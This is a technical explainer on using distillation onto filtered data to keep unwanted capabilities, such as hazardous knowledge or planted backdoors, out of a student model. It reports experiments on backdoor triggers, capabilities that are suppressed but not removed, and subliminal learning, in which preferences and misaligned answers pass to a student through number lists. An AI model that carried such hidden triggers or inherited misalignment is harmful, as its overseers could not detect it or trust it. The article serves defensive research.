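# Distilling a model onto restricted data to remove unwanted capabilities

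## What distillation copies, and what counts as removing a capability

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs, called the distillation data, and adjusts the student's weights (the numbers inside a network that training changes) until the student's outputs on those inputs are close to the teacher's. The distillation data need not include any of the teacher's training data.

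Distillation began as a way to compress models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. They wanted a model small enough to serve to many users but as accurate as a very large network, or several networks averaged together. In one test on handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs, it made 74.

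Distillation is now a routine way to make smaller language models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral AI made models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters (weights) by cutting down a 24-billion-parameter parent and then distilling from it. This took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for the Llama 3 family and 36 trillion for Qwen3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that distilling large models into small ones took a tenth of the computing hours that the full four-stage training after pretraining would have needed.

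A developer who already plans to distil a model can also try to keep an unwanted capability out of the student. If nothing in the distillation data elicits a behaviour, the student may not acquire it. Whether this works depends on what the student copies from the teacher.

### Soft labels and temperature

A network of this kind ends its calculation with one raw score for each possible output. These scores are the logits. In a language model the possible outputs are tokens, and the model computes a fresh set of logits at every position in a text. A function known as softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

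$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The list of probabilities is called the soft label. A hard label contains only one answer.

An example from Hinton and his co-authors, a photograph of a BMW, shows what the hard label loses. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Suppose the teacher's logits for the three are 4.5, 2.2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the soft label is then 90 per cent BMW, 9 per cent garbage truck and 1 per cent carrot. The probabilities for the two wrong answers give information about how the teacher generalises, since they show that it treats the car as more similar to a garbage truck than to a carrot.

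Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. At $T = 2$ the same logits give roughly 70, 22 and 7 per cent. This helps because a confident teacher often puts tiny probabilities on wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues describe one handwritten 2 with a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the other way round. The ratio between these probabilities is informative, but they are so close to zero that they barely affect training. A higher temperature makes them large enough to matter. Teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student returns to $T = 1$ afterwards.

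### The distillation loss

Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution $p$ and a student distribution $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the two distributions agree on every outcome and positive otherwise. Take the teacher above, at 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and a student that gives BMW 90 per cent but splits the remainder evenly, 5 per cent each to garbage truck and carrot:

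| Outcome | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.90) = 0 |
| Garbage truck | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.05) = 0.053 |
| Carrot | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) = −0.016 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.037 |

To reduce the loss to zero, the student has to move four percentage points from carrot to garbage truck. With the hard label "BMW", any student that gives BMW 90 per cent would have a loss of −ln 0.90, or 0.105, however it divides the other ten. Hard-label training would push BMW towards 100 per cent without favouring any particular division of the remainder.

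A text has many positions, and the distillation data has many texts, so the developer averages over both. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) gives the average over positions within one text, and adding the average over texts makes the full loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{k=1}^{L_x} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<k}) \,\|\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<k})\big)$$

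where $D$ is the distillation data, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, $x_{<k}$ is everything before position $k$, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Some developers mix in a second loss for predicting the actual next token. Mistral's team found that the KL term alone gave better results in pretraining.

The most important part of this formula for removing capabilities is the $D$ under the first sum, because inputs outside $D$ contribute nothing to the loss. Two students that match the teacher perfectly on all of $D$ both have a loss of zero, even if only one of them would reproduce some hidden behaviour of the teacher's on an input outside $D$. So the loss pushes the student neither towards the hidden behaviour nor away from it. What the student does outside $D$ depends on how it generalises from its training examples and on its initial weights.

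### Logit distillation and sequence distillation

Training the student on soft labels, as above, is called logit distillation. It requires the teacher's logits, which many companies that sell access to closed models do not expose (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026). With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a full soft label also contains more than 100,000 numbers at every position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that learned from several teachers, whose full logits were impractical to store even on disk. Its developers instead stored each teacher's last internal state and recomputed the logits when needed. A less demanding shortcut is to keep only the largest logits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) kept the top thousand.

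Sequence distillation does without logits. The teacher writes text and the student trains on that text as it would on any other. The idea comes from machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out a recipe in three steps:

1. Train a teacher.
2. Run it over the source sentences and keep the best translation that a search through likely candidates turns up for each.
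3. Train the student on those translations.

Matching the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences would have required a sum with exponentially many terms, so a single sentence was used to approximate the full distribution. On German and English, that sentence held on average just 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. Somewhat surprisingly, this was enough, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

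Most recent distillation of language models trains the student on text sampled from the teacher, according to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026). The soft label at each position becomes a single token with probability 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the loss is then the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output.

In the BMW example, a student in logit distillation gets the 1 per cent for "carrot" the first time the photograph comes up. A student trained only on sampled answers sees "carrot" only if the teacher happens to produce it, and twenty samples will contain none about 82 per cent of the time. Both methods would aim at the same distribution given unlimited samples, but with the finite sets that developers use, sampling tends to drop whatever the teacher rarely produces. This is a defect for someone who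 wants a faithful copy, though it could be an advantage for someone who hopes to leave a rare behaviour behind, since logit distillation also passes on small shifts in probability that never become visible in the text.

In a third arrangement, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. DeepSeek-V4 uses this method. On-policy distillation makes the data harder to restrict, because the developer chooses the prompts but the student generates the rest of each input.

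### Backdoors and hazardous knowledge

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues planted one by fine-tuning models to refuse, with a fixed sentence of apology, whenever the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". One of these models, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, refused every test prompt that contained the word and only 2 per cent of the same prompts without it. Someone who tested that model without knowing the word would find an ordinary assistant. Refusal is a mild behaviour, and it is convenient for experiments because it is easy to recognise.

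The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. This rate depends a good deal on what counts as the behaviour appearing. The standard version in this line of work counts only responses that contain the planted sentence word for word. That works for a teacher that memorised the sentence, but it misses refusals that a student words differently, so Mansurov and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response was a refusal. The rate on clean inputs also matters, because a model that refuses everything would score 100 per cent without having a backdoor.

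A language model can pick up hazardous knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because it learns from an enormous and mostly unfiltered body of text. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of knowledge that would help someone develop new cyberweapons. Nobody plants this knowledge deliberately, and a plain question may bring it out without any special trigger, unless later training has taught the model to refuse. Researchers often measure such knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of test questions that includes sections on biology and cybersecurity. In small experiments they also use harmless substitutes, such as treating Korean as the "hazard" in a model that should keep only its English.

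Hazardous knowledge and backdoors call for different precautions when choosing distillation data. A developer can normally name the hazardous subject and search the data for it, though the search may be difficult because a good deal of ordinary chemistry or programming is close to the dangerous kind. The developer may not know that a backdoor trigger exists, let alone what it is, but an unusual trigger is unlikely to appear in ordinary text by accident.

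### Suppressed and absent capabilities

Distillation is not the only way to go about removal. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability from a model that already has it. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the developer starts with two collections of examples: a retain set, which shows the capabilities to keep, and a forget set, which shows the ones to remove. Neither has to come from the model's original training data. (Research on privacy uses the word more strictly, for making a model equivalent to one that never had certain records in its training data.)

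It is fairly easy to get a model to stop showing a capability, but the capability often comes back. A relearning attack fine-tunes the model on forget-set data and measures how fast the old performance returns. After most unlearning methods, a few steps are enough. A capability that returns this quickly was suppressed, meaning that the model stopped showing it but its basis was still in the weights. Suppression probably happens because a small change to the weights can alter a model's outputs while leaving most of the underlying computation intact.

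When a capability is absent, the weights contain nothing to restore. Absence is hard to establish, because even a model that never learned Korean will learn some if it trains on enough Korean text. Seeing a capability appear after an attack therefore proves little about whether it was there before. A better test compares how fast the attacked model learns it with how fast an oracle model does. An oracle is a model trained from the start without any data on the unwanted capability. If the attacked model learns no faster than the oracle, the capability was, for practical purposes, absent. Oracles exist mostly in experiments, because building one means filtering the pretraining data perfectly and paying for another full training run.

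Lee and colleagues tested how much a model's outputs reveal about whether a capability has been removed. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's soft labels on both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. The bilingual model's outputs on either language were now practically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never been trained on Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the oracle did. They found the same when the capability to remove was multiplication and division. An ordinary test of outputs therefore cannot distinguish a suppressed capability from an absent one, even when the test covers the forget set. Lee and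 colleagues also found that distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialised student made the unlearning much more robust, which suggests that the starting weights make the difference.

How much this matters depends on who can change the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers decides who may fine-tune it and can screen what goes in and out, so suppression may be good enough for many purposes. It loses those controls once the weights are public. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a family of models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone customise them. The smallest takes up 4.6 gigabytes of memory, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and the largest takes 64, or about 19 in a compressed version. Fine-tuning needs more memory, but not a data centre. If a hazardous capability in such a model is only suppressed, a user can restore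 it with some relevant text and a short training run, rather than having to teach the model the subject more or less from the beginning, as they would if it were absent.

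## Choosing the distillation data: what leaving examples out removes

The simplest way to keep a capability out of a student is to leave examples of it out of the distillation data. A developer who wants an English-only model drops the Korean text, and one who is worried about cyberweapons drops anything about them. The teacher stays as it is. This takes little extra work, since the developer has to choose some data anyway, and it sometimes works. But it can fail badly, even when the filter is perfect and the student starts from random weights that carry nothing over from the teacher.

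### The argument from inputs outside the data

Since the loss ignores inputs outside the distillation data, the student's behaviour on them depends on its starting weights, its architecture and how it generalises. A very small model shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that each logit is a weighted sum of features of the input, $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$, and that feature $j$ is 1 when a backdoor's trigger word is present and 0 otherwise. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, which at a temperature of 1 is

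$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ij}} = (q_i - p_i)\, x_j$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for output $i$. If no text in the data contains the trigger, $x_j$ is always 0, the slope is always 0, and the weight never moves. A student that began as a copy of the teacher therefore keeps the teacher's weight and the backdoor with it. A student with fresh weights keeps a small random number that does nothing in particular.

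The separation is never this clean in real networks, which have many layers, and a trigger such as "BadMagic" breaks into tokens that also appear in other words, but the reasoning still roughly applies. To reproduce the backdoor, a network needs a mechanism that detects the trigger and switches to a refusal. Training builds such a mechanism in a fresh network only if it lowers the loss, which it would not do on data without the trigger. The student could still acquire the backdoor by accident, but it is unlikely to develop a particular response to a particular rare word that way.

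The formula also shows where the argument can fail. Leaving out examples sets $x_j$ to zero for features that only those examples have, but it does not set $q_i - p_i$ to zero. The teacher still gives a probability to every output on every remaining input, including outputs that belong to the unwanted capability. If some of the computation behind that capability helps the student match those probabilities, the student will learn it.

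### A digit the student never saw

In a 2015 experiment on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the distillation data and trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for images of the other nine digits. The test set still contained 1,010 threes.

| Distillation data | Correction afterwards | Errors on all test digits | Errors on threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 3s | None | 206 | 133 |
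| No 3s | Bias for 3 raised by 3.5 | 109 | 14 |

Without any correction, the student recognised 87 per cent of the threes. Most of its remaining mistakes occurred because its bias for 3, the constant added to that class's logit whatever the image, was much too low. Raising this bias increased its accuracy on threes to 98.6 per cent, although it had never seen a 3 in training. For comparison, the student trained on all ten digits made 74 errors in total.

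Hinton and his co-authors chose the value 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. A small reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, instead set the correction so that the student's average probability for 3 matched the share of 3s in ordinary data. This raised accuracy on 3s from 91.9 to 97.8 per cent, about the same as the teacher's.

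The student learned about 3s from the other digits. Every 2, 5 and 8 in the data came with the teacher's estimate of how much it looked like a 3, and a temperature of 20 made these estimates large enough to affect training. To match them, the student had to learn which strokes make a digit look like a 3, which is most of what it needed to recognise one. But the teacher gave 3 a low probability on nearly all of these images, so the student also learned that 3s hardly ever occur, which caused the low bias.

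A more extreme version trained the student on only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3 per cent of the test digits wrong, but correcting its biases for 7 and 8 reduced this to 13.2 per cent, which shows that it had learned to roughly distinguish all ten digits from images of only two.

The first test greatly overstated the removal, which is worrying for a developer who wants to remove a capability. The uncorrected student seemed to have lost part of an ability, but changing one number restored almost all of it without further training, so most of what seemed lost was only suppressed.

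### One photograph and a thousand classes

The ten digits share many strokes, and one might expect less leakage between subjects that have less in common. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, tested this with a teacher that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, which include more than 120 kinds of dog. Their distillation data came from one photograph of a city, which contains almost none of those classes. They cut the photograph into many patches, rotated, skewed and recoloured them, and trained a student with fresh weights to match the teacher's soft labels on them.

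The student then classified 69.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.5 per cent for the teacher. Although the student had not been trained on any pictures of pandas, the images that Asano and Saeed found most strongly activated its "panda" output were recognisable pandas.

This is consistent with the argument about fresh weights, because learning to recognise pandas did lower the loss here. The teacher gave "panda" a slightly different probability on each patch of street or wall, and a student that learned what caused these differences would match the teacher better. Whether the data exercises a capability therefore depends on the teacher's outputs as well as on the subject of the inputs.

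Some of the variations in this work show what the leak depends on:

- **Labels.** When the student received only the teacher's top answer for each patch, accuracy fell to 43.8 per cent. That is a large drop, but guessing would give 0.1.
- **Inputs.** With patches of random noise in place of the city, an ImageNet student stayed at 0.1 per cent. On an easier set with ten classes, though, noise alone was enough for 69 per cent.
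- **Architecture.** Students built as vision transformers reached at most 64 per cent. Asano and Saeed suspect that the convolutional design of their better students, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, helped them to extrapolate.

Leakage also occurs at the level of single training examples. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to tell whether a teacher had trained on a particular photograph of a red parrot. Using only predictions on ten other images, they were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds, and most of the others showed things of a similar red. Training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify these red things as birds. A filter that removed every bird from the distillation data would have left most of the ten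 images in. This leakage grew when the teacher's and student's data were similar, and when the temperature was higher.

### Facts with nothing in common

A 3 resembles an 8, and a panda presumably shares some texture with a wall, which leaves open whether soft labels can also pass on facts that are unrelated to one another. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested this on data with no structure. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and randomly assigned each to one of a thousand classes. They trained a teacher based on GPT-2, an early language model, to memorise the list. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for part of the list, at a temperature of 20, and tested the students on the rest.

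| Share of the list the student saw | Accuracy on the facts held out |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

Random guessing would give 0.1 per cent accuracy. The correct classes for the training facts contain no information about the held-out facts, so the student must have learned the held-out facts from the rest of the soft labels.

A simpler teacher shows how this is possible. It sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of 1,600 features, so it has 1,600 weights, and it can memorise up to about 3,200 random examples. Suppose it has memorised 2,016, and the student sees its exact logits for 80 per cent of them, or about 1,613. Each logit gives one linear equation in the teacher's weights. With 1,613 equations and 1,600 unknowns, the student can solve for the weights and then compute the teacher's answers to the other 400 or so examples. Behrens and Zdeborová found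 that accuracy on the held-out examples passed 99 per cent at just this point. Hard labels would have given the student only the sign of each sum, which is much less information.

In larger networks the student rarely recovers the whole teacher, but it can recover part of it. For this, the temperature has to be fairly high, because at a low temperature a soft label is nearly the same as a hard one. In a test on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round after a fixed number), students at a temperature of 10 recovered some, and in some cases all, of the held-out sums that the teacher had memorised. At 0.1, the student's results no longer depended on which teacher it had. The student also needs the complete soft label. When Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest entries to zero, accuracy on held-out facts fell quickly, and they suspect that the common practice of keeping only the largest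 probabilities would block much of this leakage. That practice would probably not block leakage of facts that have structure in common. On a set of a hundred image classes, Asano and Saeed's students lost only four percentage points of accuracy when they saw just the teacher's top five answers.

Another of their tests compared two ways of removing a class from the training of a small student network. When they deleted every input belonging to the class, accuracy on held-out examples of it stayed high. When they instead kept those inputs but set the class's entry to zero in the soft labels of all other inputs, accuracy on the class collapsed, while accuracy on the other classes stayed almost as high as before. The student had learned about the class mostly from the soft labels on other inputs, so deleting the class's own inputs did not remove the capability.

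The networks were small and had memorised synthetic data, and in most of the tests teacher and student had the same design. The GPT-2 students had also started from pretrained weights. It's unclear how much these results apply to a large model that has learned facts and general patterns together from ordinary text.

### When a harmless sentence leaks a fact

Addie Foote, who worked on Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments, gives an example of how the same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose a company has data centres in two places, Y and Z, and a developer doesn't want the student to know about Y. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions Y. One of the remaining sentences is "The company's data centre is in Z."

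The teacher knows about both places. When it reaches the words "data centre is in", it might give Z a probability of 55 per cent and Y 40. Suppose that the student so far knows only about Z:

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.90) = −0.271 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.05) = 0.832 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
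| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.561 |

The numbers here are only illustrative. This loss is about fifteen times the loss in the earlier BMW example, and to remove it, the student must raise its probability for Y from 5 to 40 per cent. It thus learns about the data centre in Y from a sentence that never mentions Y. Training on the same sentence as ordinary text would have pushed the probability of Z towards 100 per cent and that of Y towards zero.

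A filter could check the teacher's predictions as well as the text. Foote thinks this would be complicated, partly because checking only the teacher's top choice isn't enough. In the table above, the top choice is Z, which is harmless.

Foote also reports two attempts at filtering the data before distillation, with opposite results. In one, which used a collection of very simple children's stories called TinyStories, the student did well on the forget data even though the team had removed all of it from the distillation data. In the other, the team left out the Korean and distilled on English, and filtering was effective. Foote's explanation is that the removed and kept stories had similar contexts, so the teacher's predictions on the kept stories were enough to recover the removed ones, whereas English and Korean contexts are extremely different.

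This seems right to me as an account of the mechanism only if one adds what the teacher predicts in those contexts.

In a children's story about a park or a garden, "tree" is a plausible next word in many places, and the teacher gives it some probability in each. A Korean word is plausible almost nowhere in an English sentence. The team has not published figures for either attempt, and Foote calls the TinyStories one preliminary, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds, hazardous biology inside a large body of ordinary biology would probably behave more like "tree" in the children's stories than like Korean in English text.

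Prompts that look unrelated to a reader may also be linked inside a model. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged a model's logits in a large table, with a row for each prompt and columns for the possible continuations. They found that they could approximate the row for one prompt by adding up rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts in the right proportions. This let them generate a coherent continuation of a prompt without giving that prompt to the model. The proportions were also consistent across different language models. If a student learned the same proportions, matching the teacher on the permitted prompts would largely determine its answer to a forbidden one. This is a reason for caution about filtering by topic, but the finding concerns what the teacher's outputs contain, and a student may not learn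 all of it.

### How much memorised text students inherit

Results on passages of real text are more encouraging. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens produced the next 50 exactly. As a baseline, they fine-tuned another model of the student's size on the same passages without a teacher.

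The teacher memorised 0.33 per cent of the passages, the baseline 0.17 per cent and the student 0.07 per cent. The student memorised only 18 (0.9 per cent) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Nearly everything else the student memorised was highly repetitive or predictable text that the baseline had memorised too.

The student trained on the same million passages as the teacher, so these figures describe how much a student copies from data it sees. In a further run that bears more directly on leaving data out, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages the student had memorised and distilled again from the same teacher. The new student memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706.

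This looks so different from the random facts for three reasons. First, reciting 50 tokens exactly is a demanding test. A student that got each token right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would complete only about 8 per cent of the passages, so it could have learned a good deal about a passage and still fail. Second, the temperature was 2, whereas Behrens and Zdeborová used 20. Third, the student had to spread its capacity over about 256 million tokens of web text, whereas the list of random facts had only 6,000 short entries. The result is good news about verbatim recitation, but it does not rule out the leak in the data-centre example, where the student needs to learn just one word.

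The effect of temperature also seems to differ between these studies, but they measured different things. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced memorisation, while Jagielski and colleagues found that it increased leakage. A higher temperature flattens the teacher's confidence in the exact next token, which makes recitation less likely, but it also makes the small probabilities more visible, and these carry the information about examples outside the data.

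### Checking for shared contexts

Filtering the data is most likely to work when the unwanted behaviour and the data to be kept have few contexts in common. A developer can check this before paying for a full distillation run:

1. List the outputs that would reveal the behaviour, as well as the inputs that call for it. For Korean, these are Korean characters; for the data centre, the name of place Y. Some skills have no outputs of their own. Multiplication uses the same digits as addition, and in such a case the developer should assume that the contexts overlap.
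2. Filter the inputs, and remove near-duplicates of the teacher's own training examples on the subject if those are available.
3. Run the teacher over the remaining data and add up the probability that it gives to the listed outputs at each position, however far down the ranking they come.
4. Compare these sums with those of a small model trained only on filtered text. Any model will give some probability to a well-known place name after "data centre is in". The leak is the amount by which the teacher exceeds an ignorant guess.
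5. Distil a small student with fresh weights on a sample of the data and test it for the behaviour, both as it stands and after raising the biases of the listed outputs. The missing 3 shows why the uncorrected test is not enough.

If the teacher gives the listed outputs more probability than the ignorant guess does at only a few positions, the developer can drop those positions from the loss, or set the listed outputs to zero there and rescale the rest, which is the language-model version of deleting a class from the soft labels. If this happens throughout the data, filtering inputs will probably not be enough, and the developer has to either change the teacher so that it no longer makes these predictions or use a different kind of label.

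Text sampled from the teacher has two advantages over soft labels here. It tends to leave out outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, like the carrot in the BMW example, and a developer can search it. If the teacher gave Y a probability of 40 per cent, Y would appear within a few samples, but the developer could then delete every sample that names it. The developer therefore has to filter the teacher's output as well as the prompts.

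Sampling has drawbacks too. The student learns less from each example, and Asano and Saeed's result with top answers alone suggests that a broad skill can still transfer. Traits can also pass through sampled sequences of numbers when teacher and student have the same starting weights. Sampling also passes on more memorised text. When Borkar and colleagues trained a student on text that the teacher had generated, the student inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, against 18 with soft labels. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher recites its training data, a student trained on its output sees that data directly.

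Sampled text works better when the unwanted behaviour would appear as small probabilities spread over harmless text, and when a search can find it once it is written out. Soft labels work better when the contexts are clearly separate, as with Korean and English, or when the main worry is the teacher reproducing private or hazardous documents word for word.

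## Traits that reach the student through unrelated data

Searching the teacher's text for unwanted material works only if a reader could recognise it. A language model can also pass on a preference, or a tendency to give malicious answers, through text that seems unrelated to either. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their full account, *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits through Hidden Signals in Data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

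Unlike the leakage of facts through soft labels, subliminal learning largely depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights.

### Learning to like owls from numbers

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Take a language model and give one copy a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This copy is the teacher.
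2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on the remaining answers.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The student then names owls more often than the original model does. Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so Cloud and colleagues also trained control students on numbers from a model without the system prompt and on numbers from teachers that preferred other animals. Neither control produced the same shift.

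The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with cats on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student of the teacher that preferred cats chose them in 91.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 3.1 per cent for the original model and 2.9 per cent for the control student.

Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could transfer in the same way, and that traits could pass through code and written-out reasoning, not just numbers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, gave a Qwen teacher a malicious system prompt and had it write number sequences. The student gave no misaligned answers to the test questions before training on these sequences, but 29.5 per cent of its valid answers were misaligned afterwards.

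Most demonstrations have needed tens of thousands of examples, such as number lists, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). That is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens in a commercial distillation run.

### A digit classifier trained on noise

A much smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues uses no language. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it a hundred times with different random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network classifies handwritten digits and has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three extras with no assigned meaning.

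The teacher learned to classify digits using only its first ten outputs. Its three other outputs had no assigned meaning. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

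Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment and changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student share starting weights | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Shared start, but only the layers before the outputs can change | 73.1% |
| Shared start, but those layers are frozen | 8.4% |

The last two rows show that the transfer happens in the inner layers, which both the meaningless outputs and the digit outputs depend on. Training the teacher on digits changed those layers, which also changed its meaningless outputs. Training the student to match those meaningless outputs changed its inner layers too, which made it better at digits.

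### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved that a form of this transfer has to happen in a simplified case. The teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, which could measure how badly it classifies digits or how rarely it names owls. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, and unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular, it also reduces the student's $\mathcal{L}_T$.

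The proof is short if the student minimises squared error. Let $\Delta_T$ be the teacher's change in weights, and let $J$ be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output, on the chosen inputs, for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then move by about $J\Delta_T$. Gradient descent on the difference moves the student by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the student's step. To see whether the two steps agree, multiply them together:

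$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on these inputs unchanged to a first approximation. Using KL divergence instead of squared error weights the formula by the output probabilities, which doesn't change the sign.

The argument requires the same $J$ for both the effect of the teacher's weights on its outputs and the student's correction. A toy example shows how the argument fails when $J$ differs. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight $w$, a "number" output of $3w$ and a "trait" output of $2w$. A second student has a different starting point and a number output of $-3w$.

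| Model | $w$ | Number output | Trait output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Teacher, after learning the trait | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Student from the shared start, after matching the number output | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Second student, before training | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Second student, after matching the number output | −1.1 | 3.3 | −2.2 |

Both students match the teacher's number output exactly, but the first gains the trait while the second moves away from it. In a network with billions of weights, training would push an unrelated student both toward and away from the trait, and these pushes would tend to cancel out.

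The theorem gives the direction of the effect but no minimum size, so the effect could be too small to notice. It also covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher that has moved further from the shared start gives the student a clearer signal at first, but practical training may then recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

Kitkana and Arora found that, over a full training run, the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit classification 78 per cent of the time. The average cosine similarity between the student's steps and the direction that improves digit classification was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. This small alignment caused the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each step, the student's accuracy on digits fell from 55 to 10 per cent, while its distillation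 loss followed almost the same curve. A developer who watched only the loss could not have told which student had acquired the ability.

The theorem also does not directly apply to the best-known experiments, in which the teacher is the original model with a system prompt. The prompt does not change the weights, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. The effect of the owl-loving teacher's numbers on the student therefore needs another explanation.

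### How numbers can carry a preference

An early proposal was that some tokens are entangled, so making a particular number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, removed the entangled tokens and still saw the transfer. They traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. The transfer disappeared when they excluded these positions from the loss. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not why training on it makes the student prefer owls.

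Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the models for the answer. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues computed one by averaging the difference between the model's internal states with the animal prompt and with a neutral one. Three tests support their explanation:

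- Adding the vector to a model without the animal prompt produced numbers that transferred the preference.
- Removing it from the prompted teacher produced numbers that transferred almost nothing.
- Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a similar vector of their own, and undoing that change removed more than half of the preference.

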